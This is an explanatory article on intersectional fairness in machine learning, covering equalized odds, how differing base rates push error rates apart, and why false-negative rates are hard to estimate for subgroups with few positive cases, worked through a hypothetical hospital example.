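# Intersectional fairness when subgroups have few positive cases

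## Equalized odds, intersectional groups and base rates

Research on intersectional fairness in machine learning examines whether a predictive model works as well for people with a particular combination of attributes, such as Black women, as it does for everyone else. It grew out of research on single attributes, which compared how well models work for women and men, or for Black and White people. It uses the same tools, which mostly compare error rates. But the share of positive cases that a model misses can be calculated only from the positive cases in a group, and a group of a thousand people may contain just five.

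### Error rates and equalized odds

Some models make a yes-or-no prediction about each person, such as whether a patient needs follow-up care or an applicant will repay a loan. A positive case is a person who truly has the outcome being predicted, whether that outcome is good, like a repaid loan, or bad, like a tumour. Comparing the prediction with the truth gives four possible results. A true positive is a positive case that the model flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive, or false alarm, is a person without the outcome whom the model flags, and a true negative is a person without the outcome whom it does not flag.

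Four rates follow from these counts, each of them calculated separately for every group:

- base rate = positive cases ÷ everyone in the group
- false-negative rate (FNR) = missed positive cases ÷ all positive cases
- true-positive rate (TPR) = found positive cases ÷ all positive cases, which equals 1 − FNR
- false-positive rate (FPR) = false alarms ÷ all negative cases

The denominator of a group's FNR is its number of positive cases, not its total size. If a group has 1,000 members and a base rate of 0.5%, the denominator of its FNR is 5 and the denominator of its FPR is 995. So the same group can have a well-measured FPR and an FNR that changes by 20 percentage points when one positive case is classified differently.

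Whether false negatives or false positives do more harm depends on what the model predicts. *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, a tutorial by Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, contrasts two medical cases. When a model checks scans for cancer, false negatives are more harmful because a missed tumour can delay life-saving treatment. False positives do more harm when a model classifies psychiatric patients as having either schizophrenia or an affective disorder such as depression, since a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia brings stigma and unnecessary treatment.

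A low FNR benefits a group only where being flagged brings something its members want. The COMPAS tool flags defendants it considers likely to reoffend, so a defendant wrongly rated as low-risk benefits from the mistake. The tutorial notes that Black defendants had a lower FNR and a higher FPR than White defendants under COMPAS. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants, because those who reoffended were less likely to be wrongly rated as low-risk, and those who didn't were more likely to be wrongly rated as high-risk.

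Equalized odds is a rule about these rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as an alternative to demographic parity, the rule that a model should select the same share of each group. They found two faults in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, provided the percentages match. And where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds requires instead that the prediction be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and A for the group, the yes-or-no version is

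A classifier's prediction Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a binary group attribute A and true outcome Y if Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0. This means the two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

With y = 1 this is equality of TPRs, and with y = 0 it is equality of FPRs. A model that makes no errors always satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which requires only the y = 1 condition. They treat Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so under equal opportunity people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan regardless of group. Real models rarely achieve exact equality, so in practice the constraint allows gaps up to a set tolerance, such as five or ten percentage points.

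That work treats the true rates as known and ignores sampling error, an assumption that matters a good deal once the groups get small. With a single two-valued attribute, the rule needs only eight numbers, one for each combination of group, truth and prediction. The paper argues that all eight can be estimated very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. Ignoring sampling error therefore seems sensible for two large groups, but a second two-valued attribute doubles the eight cells to sixteen, and the new cells may not be balanced.

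### Combinations of race and gender

Computer science inherited from law the concern that a system that is fair to women and fair to Black people may still be unfair to Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that American courts considered discrimination along one axis at a time. In practice, they treated sex discrimination as what happened to White women and race discrimination as what happened to Black men. The law therefore protected Black women only to the extent that their experience coincided with one or the other, a problem she called intersectionality.

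Her first example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. Five Black women sued over a "last hired, first fired" layoff rule at a St. Louis car plant, which they said perpetuated the company's past discrimination. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 137 Black women in 1973, and by late that year 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers were Black women. The layoffs of January 1974 included every Black woman in production, so the janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

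The trial court saw no sex discrimination in this because General Motors had been hiring women for years, though those women were White. The court wanted the race claim merged with another lawsuit and refused to hear the two claims as one, saying the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both". The appeals court did not fully accept that reasoning. It upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and reversed the rest.

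A second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, is closer to the statistical problem. The plaintiff, a Black woman, alleged discrimination in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove a disparity with figures on Black women alone. The court observed that promoting only two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and it declined to find a disparate impact from so small a shortfall. Crenshaw points out that an employer may have too few Black women on its staff for any result to reach statistical significance.

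The law has since changed in at least some places. Bloomberg Law's *Intersectional Bias Claims Poised to Grow After California Law* (2024) describes a first-of-its-kind California statute that protects workers from discrimination based on two or more traits together and fills gaps left by conflicting court rulings. The statute's definition of intersectionality, quoted in the law firm Manatt's *California Employers Face New Employment Laws*, specifically mentions Black women "as compared to Black men and White women".

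Machine-learning researchers have mostly adopted a thin version of intersectionality, in which fairness means similar metrics across subgroups. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) object in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* that this leaves out power, social context and the aim of social justice. They ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care about more equal errors if she had little opportunity to contest them. That seems a fair criticism of treating subgroup metrics as the whole of intersectionality. Subgroup metrics are still useful, though, because checking one attribute at a time can miss large differences between subgroups.

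*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. A lender has 400 applicants, 100 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and 50 in each group would repay. The model approves all the Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. It therefore approves 100 of the 200 applicants in each marginal group (a group that shares one attribute, such as women), including 50 of the 100 who would repay and 50 of the 100 who would default. The model satisfies equalized odds exactly by race and by gender, but it rejects every Black woman and every White man who would repay.

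Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they stress that it can arise by accident as well as by design. In their experiments, ordinary learning methods produced violations similar to the lender's on real data. Their remedy weights each subgroup's disparity by the subgroup's share of the population, so it tolerates larger disparities in small groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, reports that a follow-up study by the same researchers found that models trained with standard fairness methods often passed the single-attribute checks but still treated intersectional groups badly.

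Other evidence supports this. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) cites the best-known case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial gender-classification software. The audit found larger accuracy gaps for Black women than the results for single-attribute groups would suggest. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study on government data, found a neural network that performed fairly for the category "Africa" as a whole but significantly unfairly for the subgroup "Africa Muslim".

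The Fairlearn tutorial shows the arithmetic with simulated patients. A check by race alone already reveals a worrying gap, with an FPR for schizophrenia of 12.6% for Black patients and 4.4% for White patients. Splitting by sex as well gives 28% for Black men and 7.7% for Black women. These rates correspond to 7 false alarms among 25 Black men without schizophrenia and 6 among 78 Black women without it, so the combined rate for Black patients mostly reflected the rate for women. A marginal error rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by the number of negative cases for the FPR and positive cases for the FNR.

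For a long time, researchers usually checked fairness on one attribute at a time. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle more than a binary attribute, but only seven of those papers reported results on more than one attribute at a time. The paper lists shrinking group sizes as one of the main difficulties in considering more attributes. Two binary attributes make four intersectional groups and five make 32, while the dataset stays the same size.

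### A hospital with four groups

An invented example shows how this affects the FNR. A hospital uses a model to select patients for follow-up care and tests it on 10,000 people. A positive case is a patient who needs the care, and a false negative is a patient who needs it but does not get it.

| Group | People | Positive cases | Base rate | Missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 800 | 20% | 200 | 25% |
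| White women | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 120 | 30% |
| Black men | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 36 | 30% |
| Black women | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |

The test set has as many Black women as Black men, but only five of the women are positive cases. A real hospital should ask why, since fewer Black women may need the care, or fewer may have had their need recorded. The model identifies all five and raises 20 false alarms among the 995 Black women who do not need care, an FPR of 2.0%.

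Suppose the hospital checks one attribute at a time. The model misses 120 of the 405 positive cases among women, an FNR of 29.6%, and 236 of the 920 among men, an FNR of 25.7%. The middle column below shows these rates and the rates by race. The last column shows what the rates would be if the model had missed all five Black women instead of none.

| Marginal group | FNR, no Black women missed | FNR, all five missed |
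|---|---|---|
| Women | 29.6% | 30.9% |
| Men | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Black patients | 28.8% | 32.8% |
| White patients | 26.7% | 26.7% |

In the middle column, the gap between women and men is 4.0 points and the gap between Black and White patients is 2.1, so the model passes both checks at a five-point tolerance. In the last column, the model misses every Black woman who needs care. Their FNR rises from 0% to 100%, but the rate for all women rises by only 1.2 points. The rate for Black patients rises by 4 points because it is based on only 125 positive cases. The gaps are now 5.2 and 6.1 points. A hospital with a five-point tolerance would narrowly reject the model, but it could not tell from the marginal figures that the errors affecting Black women were the reason. At a ten-point tolerance, the model would still pass both checks.

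This happens because the women's FNR weights each group by its number of positive cases. Black women are a fifth of the women in the test set but only 5 of the 405 women who are positive cases, so their results can shift the women's FNR by at most 5/405, or 1.2 percentage points. At the lender, Black women were half of all the creditworthy women, and rejecting every one of them didn't show in the marginal rates only because the model approved every White woman. At the hospital, the failure can go unnoticed without any other group being treated unusually well, because Black women have too few positive cases to change the marginal rates much.

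One repair is to constrain the four intersectional groups directly instead of checking race and gender separately, so that the FNR of Black women counts as much as any other group's. This constraint would compare rates of 25%, 30%, 30% and 0%, but the 0% would have been 20% if the model had missed one person, so it is unclear whether the constraint would work any better than the two checks it replaces.

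## Why different base rates alone push error rates apart

The hospital's FNR for Black women could differ from the other groups' rates for two reasons. One is sampling error, since five positive cases are too few to measure a rate well. The other is that groups with different base rates usually have different error rates, even when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly. This second difference would remain even if the hospital tested its model on millions of patients.

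### Chouldechova's identity

The link between base rates and error rates runs through one more quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who are positive cases. A group of N people with base rate p contains pN positive cases, and the model finds pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each one it finds, it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the (1 − p)N negative cases gives the FPR, and N cancels:

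FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the dispute over COMPAS. The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any yes-or-no model that finds at least one positive case. For Black women at the hospital, 5 of the 25 flags were correct, a PPV of 20%. The identity therefore gives an FPR of (0.005/0.995) × 4 × 1, or 2.0%, which matches the direct count.

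Suppose a model has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in each of two groups of 30,000 people, and only the base rates differ.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 6,000 | 150 |
| Positive cases found | 4,200 | 105 |
| False alarms | 2,800 | 70 |
| Negative cases | 24,000 | 29,850 |
| FPR | 11.7% | 0.23% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of positive cases in each, yet one group's FPR is about 50 times the other's. The model could satisfy equalized odds, but it would have to raise about 3,480 false alarms in the low-base-rate group instead of 70, and the PPV there would fall to 2.9%. When base rates differ, a model can have equal error rates or equal PPVs across groups, but not both unless it makes no errors.

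This is roughly what happened with COMPAS. ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates differed by race, and Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that its PPVs were about equal for Black and White defendants. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, those base rates would make the FPR for Black defendants 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two because Black defendants also had a lower FNR.

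Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 30%, 30% are positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in each group.
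- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Similarly, a score can nearly meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short argument for results of this kind. Let m₁ be the average score of positive cases and m₀ the average score of negative cases, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. A calibrated score averages out to the group's base rate, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

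p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive case must score 1 and every negative case 0. Smola and Smola also prove more generally that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite set of fairness criteria of the kind they study and still violate another.

### One threshold for everyone

These results show that some measure must differ between the groups, but which one depends on how the model turns risks into decisions. Suppose a hospital flags everyone whose risk of needing care is at least 20%, and its model can distinguish only two kinds of patient, those with a 50% risk and those with a 5% risk. Both estimates are correct in both groups.

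| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk (flagged) | 400 | 40 |
| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 600 | 960 |
| Positive cases | 230 | 68 |
| Base rate | 23% | 6.8% |
| Positive cases missed | 30 | 48 |
| FNR | 13% | 71% |
| FPR | 26% | 2% |

The hospital treats any two patients with the same risk identically, but it misses 13% of the positive cases in group A and 71% in group B. Most positive cases in group B come from its many low-risk patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a less simplified example, where a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30% give the lower-base-rate group a higher FNR and a lower FPR at every shared threshold.

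Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality. Whether a model applies the same threshold to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates also count everyone far from it. The problem first came up in tests for discrimination by people, such as police officers deciding whom to search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes hypothetical groups whose search rates and search success rates wrongly suggest discrimination because guilt is easier to recognise in one group than in the other.

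In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a medical example based on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the White Americans in the data. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that to equalize those rates, doctors would have to screen some people at relatively low risk and leave out others at higher risk.

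### When a low base rate implies a high FNR

Group B had the lower base rate and the higher FNR. This is common but not inevitable, and three assumptions together guarantee that the lower-base-rate group's FNR is at least as high:

1. The same threshold applies to both groups.
2. The risk estimates are correct in both groups.
3. The higher the risk level, the smaller the lower-base-rate group's share of the people at that level.

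The third assumption is a version of the monotone likelihood ratio property. It leads to the result because the number of positive cases at any risk level is the number of people at that level multiplied by the risk, and this multiplier is the same for both groups. The lower-base-rate group's share of positive cases therefore also falls as risk rises, so a larger fraction of its positive cases than of the other group's lies below the threshold. The same reasoning applied to negative cases gives it a lower FPR.

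Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, checked this property in data on lending, bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops. It held approximately in every comparison of Black or Hispanic people with White people. This is decent evidence for large racial groups, but the comparisons did not split those groups by gender. The property can fail when outcomes are easier to predict in the group with the lower base rate. For example, if few Black women needed follow-up care but all who did had unmistakable symptoms, a model could find every one of them.

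The second assumption can fail when a model ignores group membership. In the diabetes data, Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that leaves out race overestimates the risk of White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that a nominal 1.5% threshold acts like a 1% threshold for White patients and a 3% threshold for Asian patients. The lower effective threshold reduces the FNR of White patients, who have the lower base rate.

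Different base rates do not always lead to different error rates. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes label shift, in which positive cases look alike in every group, negative cases do too, and only the base rate varies. For example, a disease might produce the same scans in everyone but be rarer in some groups. A model that uses only the scan has the same FNR and FPR in every group, but its risk estimates are wrong because the same scan implies a lower risk where the disease is rarer. If the model is also given the patient's group, it can correct the estimates, but it will then miss more positive cases in the group with the rarer disease.

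At the hospital, the other three groups have FNRs of 25% to 30% and much higher base rates than Black women. If the three assumptions hold, the true FNR for Black women should be at least as high as theirs, so the observed 0% is probably partly luck. Bad records could also explain it, because if doctors record Black women's need for care only when it is obvious, the model may find every recorded case while missing many unrecorded ones. Either way, the 0% is weak evidence that the model works unusually well for Black women.

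### Whether error rates should be equal at all

Some researchers conclude that equal error rates are a poor target. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied how courts decide which defendants to detain before trial. They proved that a single risk threshold best balances preventing violent crime against avoiding detention, if all detentions are equally harmful and all crimes are equally harmful. The best way to equalize false positive rates is to give each race its own threshold, but then the court releases some defendants who are riskier than others it detains.

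An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), illustrates this with the Florida data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. If the best threshold for everyone is 25%, equalizing FPRs requires a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures in reverse, but its argument only works in this order.) The standard is then too strict for White defendants and too lenient for Black defendants. The lenient standard harms Black communities if violent crime mostly affects people in the defendant's own community.

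Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a group's FPR can fall for reasons that don't help its members. They equalized the FPRs in the Florida data by discarding information about Black defendants until the predictions for them were barely better than random. In another example, police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences. The new defendants are low-risk, so courts release them, and they enlarge the denominator of the FPR without adding false positives. The FPR for Black defendants falls even though the police are treating Black people worse. The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), arguing that equality of FPRs does not track anything about fairness.

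Defenders of error-rate comparisons object that the base rates may result from unfair treatment. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) traces higher arrest rates among Black Americans partly to redlining, which shaped where people could live and borrow, and to stop-and-frisk policing. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police often arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor drug crimes. A model that predicts arrests accurately will then overstate Black people's risk of committing crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, which researchers consider less prone to this bias.

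Unequal error rates have consequences even when different base rates alone cause them. Chouldechova analysed a policy in which defendants rated high-risk receive longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in FPRs. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and the FPRs differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher FPR serve 2.4 months more on average.

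The critics seem right that a gap in error rates is weak evidence of an unfair decision rule when base rates differ. But their preferred rule, applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates, depends on labels that record the right outcome. Pfohl and colleagues support both points. They find that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even in representative data, and warn that under selection bias the usual checks may be invalid without assumptions about how the bias arose. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) suggests addressing the social causes of unequal base rates. This would remove the conflict, but a model's developer cannot do it.

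### Gaps larger than base rates explain

One compromise between the two sides is to allow a limited gap in error rates. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimizing a weighted sum of errors while keeping gaps in false negative rates within a tolerance. But that tolerance does not depend on how far apart the groups' base rates are.

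*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) makes the permitted gap in error rates depend on the difference in risk between groups. It responds to an approach that accepts any gap that risk explains. Suppose everyone in group A has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in group B has a 49% chance, and a court rates anyone above 50% as high-risk. The false positive rate is then 100% in group A and 0% in group B. The two-point difference in risk explains the whole gap but hardly seems enough to justify it.

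Their criterion compares a subgroup S with everyone else. If S has the higher average risk, it requires

FPR(S) − FPR(everyone else) ≤ λ × [risk(S) − risk(everyone else)]

where each risk is an average over negative cases. If S does not have the higher average risk, its FPR must not exceed the FPR for everyone else. The user sets λ by weighing the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of unequal error rates. Setting λ to zero permits no excess in S's FPR, while a very large λ lets small differences in risk justify almost any gap. In the example, the gap of 100 points passes only if λ is at least 50. If the risks were 99% and 1%, a λ of just over 1 would be enough.

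Menghani and colleagues built IJDI-Scan, which searches intersectional subgroups for the most statistically significant violations. In their experiments, it detected violations best at intermediate values of λ. A parallel criterion covers TPRs. At the hospital, the TPR is 100% for Black women and 73% for everyone else. If the Black women who need care have lower estimated risks than other patients who need it, their higher TPR is an unjustified advantage under the criterion, although it is unlikely to be statistically significant with five cases.

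Biased labels also affect the criterion, because it relies on risks estimated from recorded outcomes. If the hospital under-records Black women's need for care, their estimated risk falls, and the criterion allows the model to miss a larger share of those who need care.

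## Estimating an error rate from a handful of positive cases

The hospital's model found all five Black women who needed follow-up care, so its FNR for those five women is exactly 0%. But a fairness check is meant to predict how the model will treat future patients, and five women are a very small sample for that.

### Five positive cases, six possible rates

Let p be the true FNR for Black women, meaning the share the model would miss among all the Black women who might come to the hospital needing care. If the five in the test set are a random sample of them, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

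P(k misses in n positive cases) = [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The formula still holds for a random sample even though some women's need is easier to detect than others', but p is then the average. If several of the five came from the same clinic, their results would probably be correlated, and the sample would provide even less information.

With five positive cases, the observed FNR can take only six values. The table gives the chance of each value under three possible true FNRs.

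| Missed | Observed FNR | If the true FNR is 10% | If it is 30% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59% | 17% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 36% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 31% | 23% |
| 3 | 60% | 1% | 13% | 35% |
| 4 | 80% | <1% | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | <1% | <1% | 8% |

If the model misses 30% of Black women who need care, about the same as in the other groups, it has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of missing none of these five. With only five cases, the closest the observed rate can get to 30% is 20% or 40%, and there is a 33% chance that it is further off than that.

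Zero misses is 3.5 times as likely if the true FNR is 10% as if it is 30%, so the hospital's result is mild evidence that its model does well for Black women. A single miss would have been about equally likely under both rates, so it would have given the hospital almost no evidence about which was right.

### Groups with no positive cases

Smaller groups may have no positive cases. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 300 Black women has a 22% chance of containing none. The sample's FNR is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

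Splitting a dataset for training and testing makes this more common. If a dataset contains five positive cases from a group and an analyst sets aside 30% of the records at random for testing, there is a 17% chance that none of the five ends up in the test set. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) split several standard datasets at random 20 times each, and some intersectional groups had no members at all in some of the test sets.

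*Intersecting Groups*, a page in the user guide for the fairness library Fairlearn, explains that an intersection with no members gets the value NaN ("not a number"). But the documentation for Fairlearn's true-positive-rate function does not state what the function returns for a group that has members but no positive cases.

The user guide warns that small intersections produce noisy metrics, and it strongly suggests reporting each group's size with count(). Group size is useful for judging accuracy, which is calculated over all members, but TPR is calculated only over positive cases. For the hospital's Black women, count() would return 1,000 because it counts every member. In the guide's example, three of the six groups have one positive case each, and their TPRs are 0%, 0% and 100%.

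AIF360, a similar toolkit from IBM, has a function that returns the number of positive cases, which an analyst needs here. The documentation for its main FNR function defines the rate as false negatives divided by positives, but gives no rule for a denominator of zero. AIF360 also has a variant of the FNR, based on predicted probabilities, that lets the user choose whether division by zero returns 0, 1, or 0 with a warning (the "warn" setting).

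Returning a false negative rate of 0 for a group with no positive cases seems a poor choice, because the group then looks the same as one whose positive cases the model always finds. Returning 1 makes it look as if the model missed every positive case. Leaving the rate blank avoids both mistakes.

### Why the textbook interval fails at zero

The usual way to express uncertainty about a rate is a 95% confidence interval. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

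observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n]

The term under the square root estimates how much the observed rate would vary from sample to sample. When the observed rate is zero, that term is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the FNR were known exactly. The interval is the same for one woman with no misses as it is for five.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. For zero misses, its upper end, u, is the true FNR at which the chance of seeing no misses would be 2.5%. With five positive cases, solving (1 − u)^5 = 0.025 gives u = 52%, so the interval is 0% to 52%.

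| Missed out of 5 | Wald interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 17% to 103% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 45% to 115% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

Several of the Wald intervals include impossible rates, but a bigger problem is that they miss the true rate too often. If the true FNR is 30%, the Wald interval contains it in only 80% of samples. The exact interval contains it in 99.8%, which is conservative for a nominal 95% interval. Other intervals come closer to 95% on average, but no method can give a precise estimate from five cases.

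Ferrara and colleagues give an example from Adult, a dataset of US census records that researchers use to predict who earns over $50,000. They compared the share of people predicted to be high earners in each group with the share among everyone else. One group consisted of two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other". The Wald interval for the gap between them and everyone else ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which looks precise, but a Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points.

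Bootstrapping, a common alternative, gave the same narrow interval as the Wald formula. A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new datasets, with replacement, from the original one, so it cannot produce an outcome that the original lacks. If the model missed none of a group's positive cases, every new dataset drawn from them will also contain no misses.

### How many positive cases are enough

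Rearranging the Wald formula gives the number of positive cases needed for a chosen margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

The formula works reasonably well here because the resulting samples are much larger than five. The table assumes a true FNR of 30%.

| Margin of error | Positive cases | People, at a 20% base rate | People, at a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 21 | 105 | 4,200 |
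| ±10 points | 81 | 405 | 16,200 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 1,615 | 64,600 |

To estimate the FNR for Black women to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need data on about 16,000 Black women instead of 1,000. Reliably detecting a difference between groups takes even more data. If the model missed 40% of Black women who need care and a known 30% of everyone else, the hospital would need about 172 positive cases, or 34,000 Black women, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Data for fairness audits also tend to be scarce to begin with, since someone has to establish each person's true outcome (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*).

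Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proved a general result of this kind for equalized odds with two groups. Their test measures the gaps in TPR and FPR between the groups and raises a flag if the larger gap exceeds α/2. They showed that the test gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, both for models with no true gap and for models with a gap of α or more, if the sample size satisfies

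n > 16 × ln(32/δ)/(α² × P_min)

Here P_min is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and true outcome. Halving P_min doubles the sufficient sample size, however much data there is on everyone else, and halving α quadruples it.

Suppose the hospital compares Black women with all other patients and wants to detect a ten-point gap with 95% confidence. Black women who need care make up 0.05% of its patients, so the formula gives a sample size of about 20.7 million people, including about 10,000 Black women who need care. This is far more than the binomial calculation suggests because the formula gives a worst-case guarantee with loose constants. A sample of that size is sufficient, but a much smaller one may be too. The formula is more useful for showing how the required sample size depends on the rarest combination.

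Woodworth and colleagues also showed why exact equality should not be required in a sample. If one group has two positive cases and another has three, the first group's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The two can match only at 0 or 1. If the groups also have two and three negative cases, the only useful model that achieves exact equalized odds on the sample is a perfect one. Constant predictors, which flag everyone or no one, also achieve it.

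Having more positive cases doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A group with 5 positive cases and a group with 120 can have equal error rates at any multiple of 20%, but if the larger group gains one more positive case, the rates can be equal only at 0% or 100%. Even when the rates in a sample are equal, the true rates almost certainly aren't. Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow the error rates to differ within a tolerance. They apply the tolerance to error rates rather than to each group's share of all errors, because a model could meet a tolerance on shares while doing arbitrarily badly on a rare group.

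### Size-adaptive tests and the resolution limit

Under a fixed tolerance, a ten-point gap counts the same whether it comes from ten people or ten thousand. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing the tolerance with a hypothesis test of whether a gap as large as the observed one could plausibly arise by chance if the true gap were zero. Their method, Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, uses one of two tests depending on how much data there is.

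The method was developed mainly for demographic parity, so the gap is the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. People fall into four cells, according to whether they were selected and whether they belong to the group. If every cell contains at least 30 people, the method uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error and reports a violation if the result is too large to attribute to chance.

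If any cell contains fewer than 30, the method uses a Bayesian test:

1. Start with a flat prior, called a Dirichlet prior, over the four cells' shares of the population. In effect, this adds one imaginary person to each cell.
2. Update the prior with the observed counts, which follow a multinomial distribution (the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes).
3. Draw many sets of four shares from the updated distribution and calculate the gap for each set.
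4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps, and report a violation if the range excludes zero.

The same steps work for the FNR if the cells count missed and found positive cases. At the hospital, the counts are 0 missed and 5 found among Black women, and 356 missed and 964 found among everyone else. The Bayesian test finds no violation. Its 95% range for the gap is roughly −27 to +19 points, so the model's FNR for Black women could be much lower than for other patients or substantially higher.

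The flat prior raises the estimated FNR for Black women from 0% to 14%. An auditor could base the prior on other groups' results instead, as *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) does.

The cutoff of 30 is a rule of thumb, but Ferrara and colleagues checked it on the Adult data. When they allowed the Wald test for cells with as few as one person, they found 1,159 violations across all groups and splits. With a cutoff of 20 or more, the total settled at about 1,097. The 60 or so extra violations probably came from intervals that were too narrow. On the COMPAS data, a fixed ten-point threshold flagged one small group in about half of the random splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in every split.

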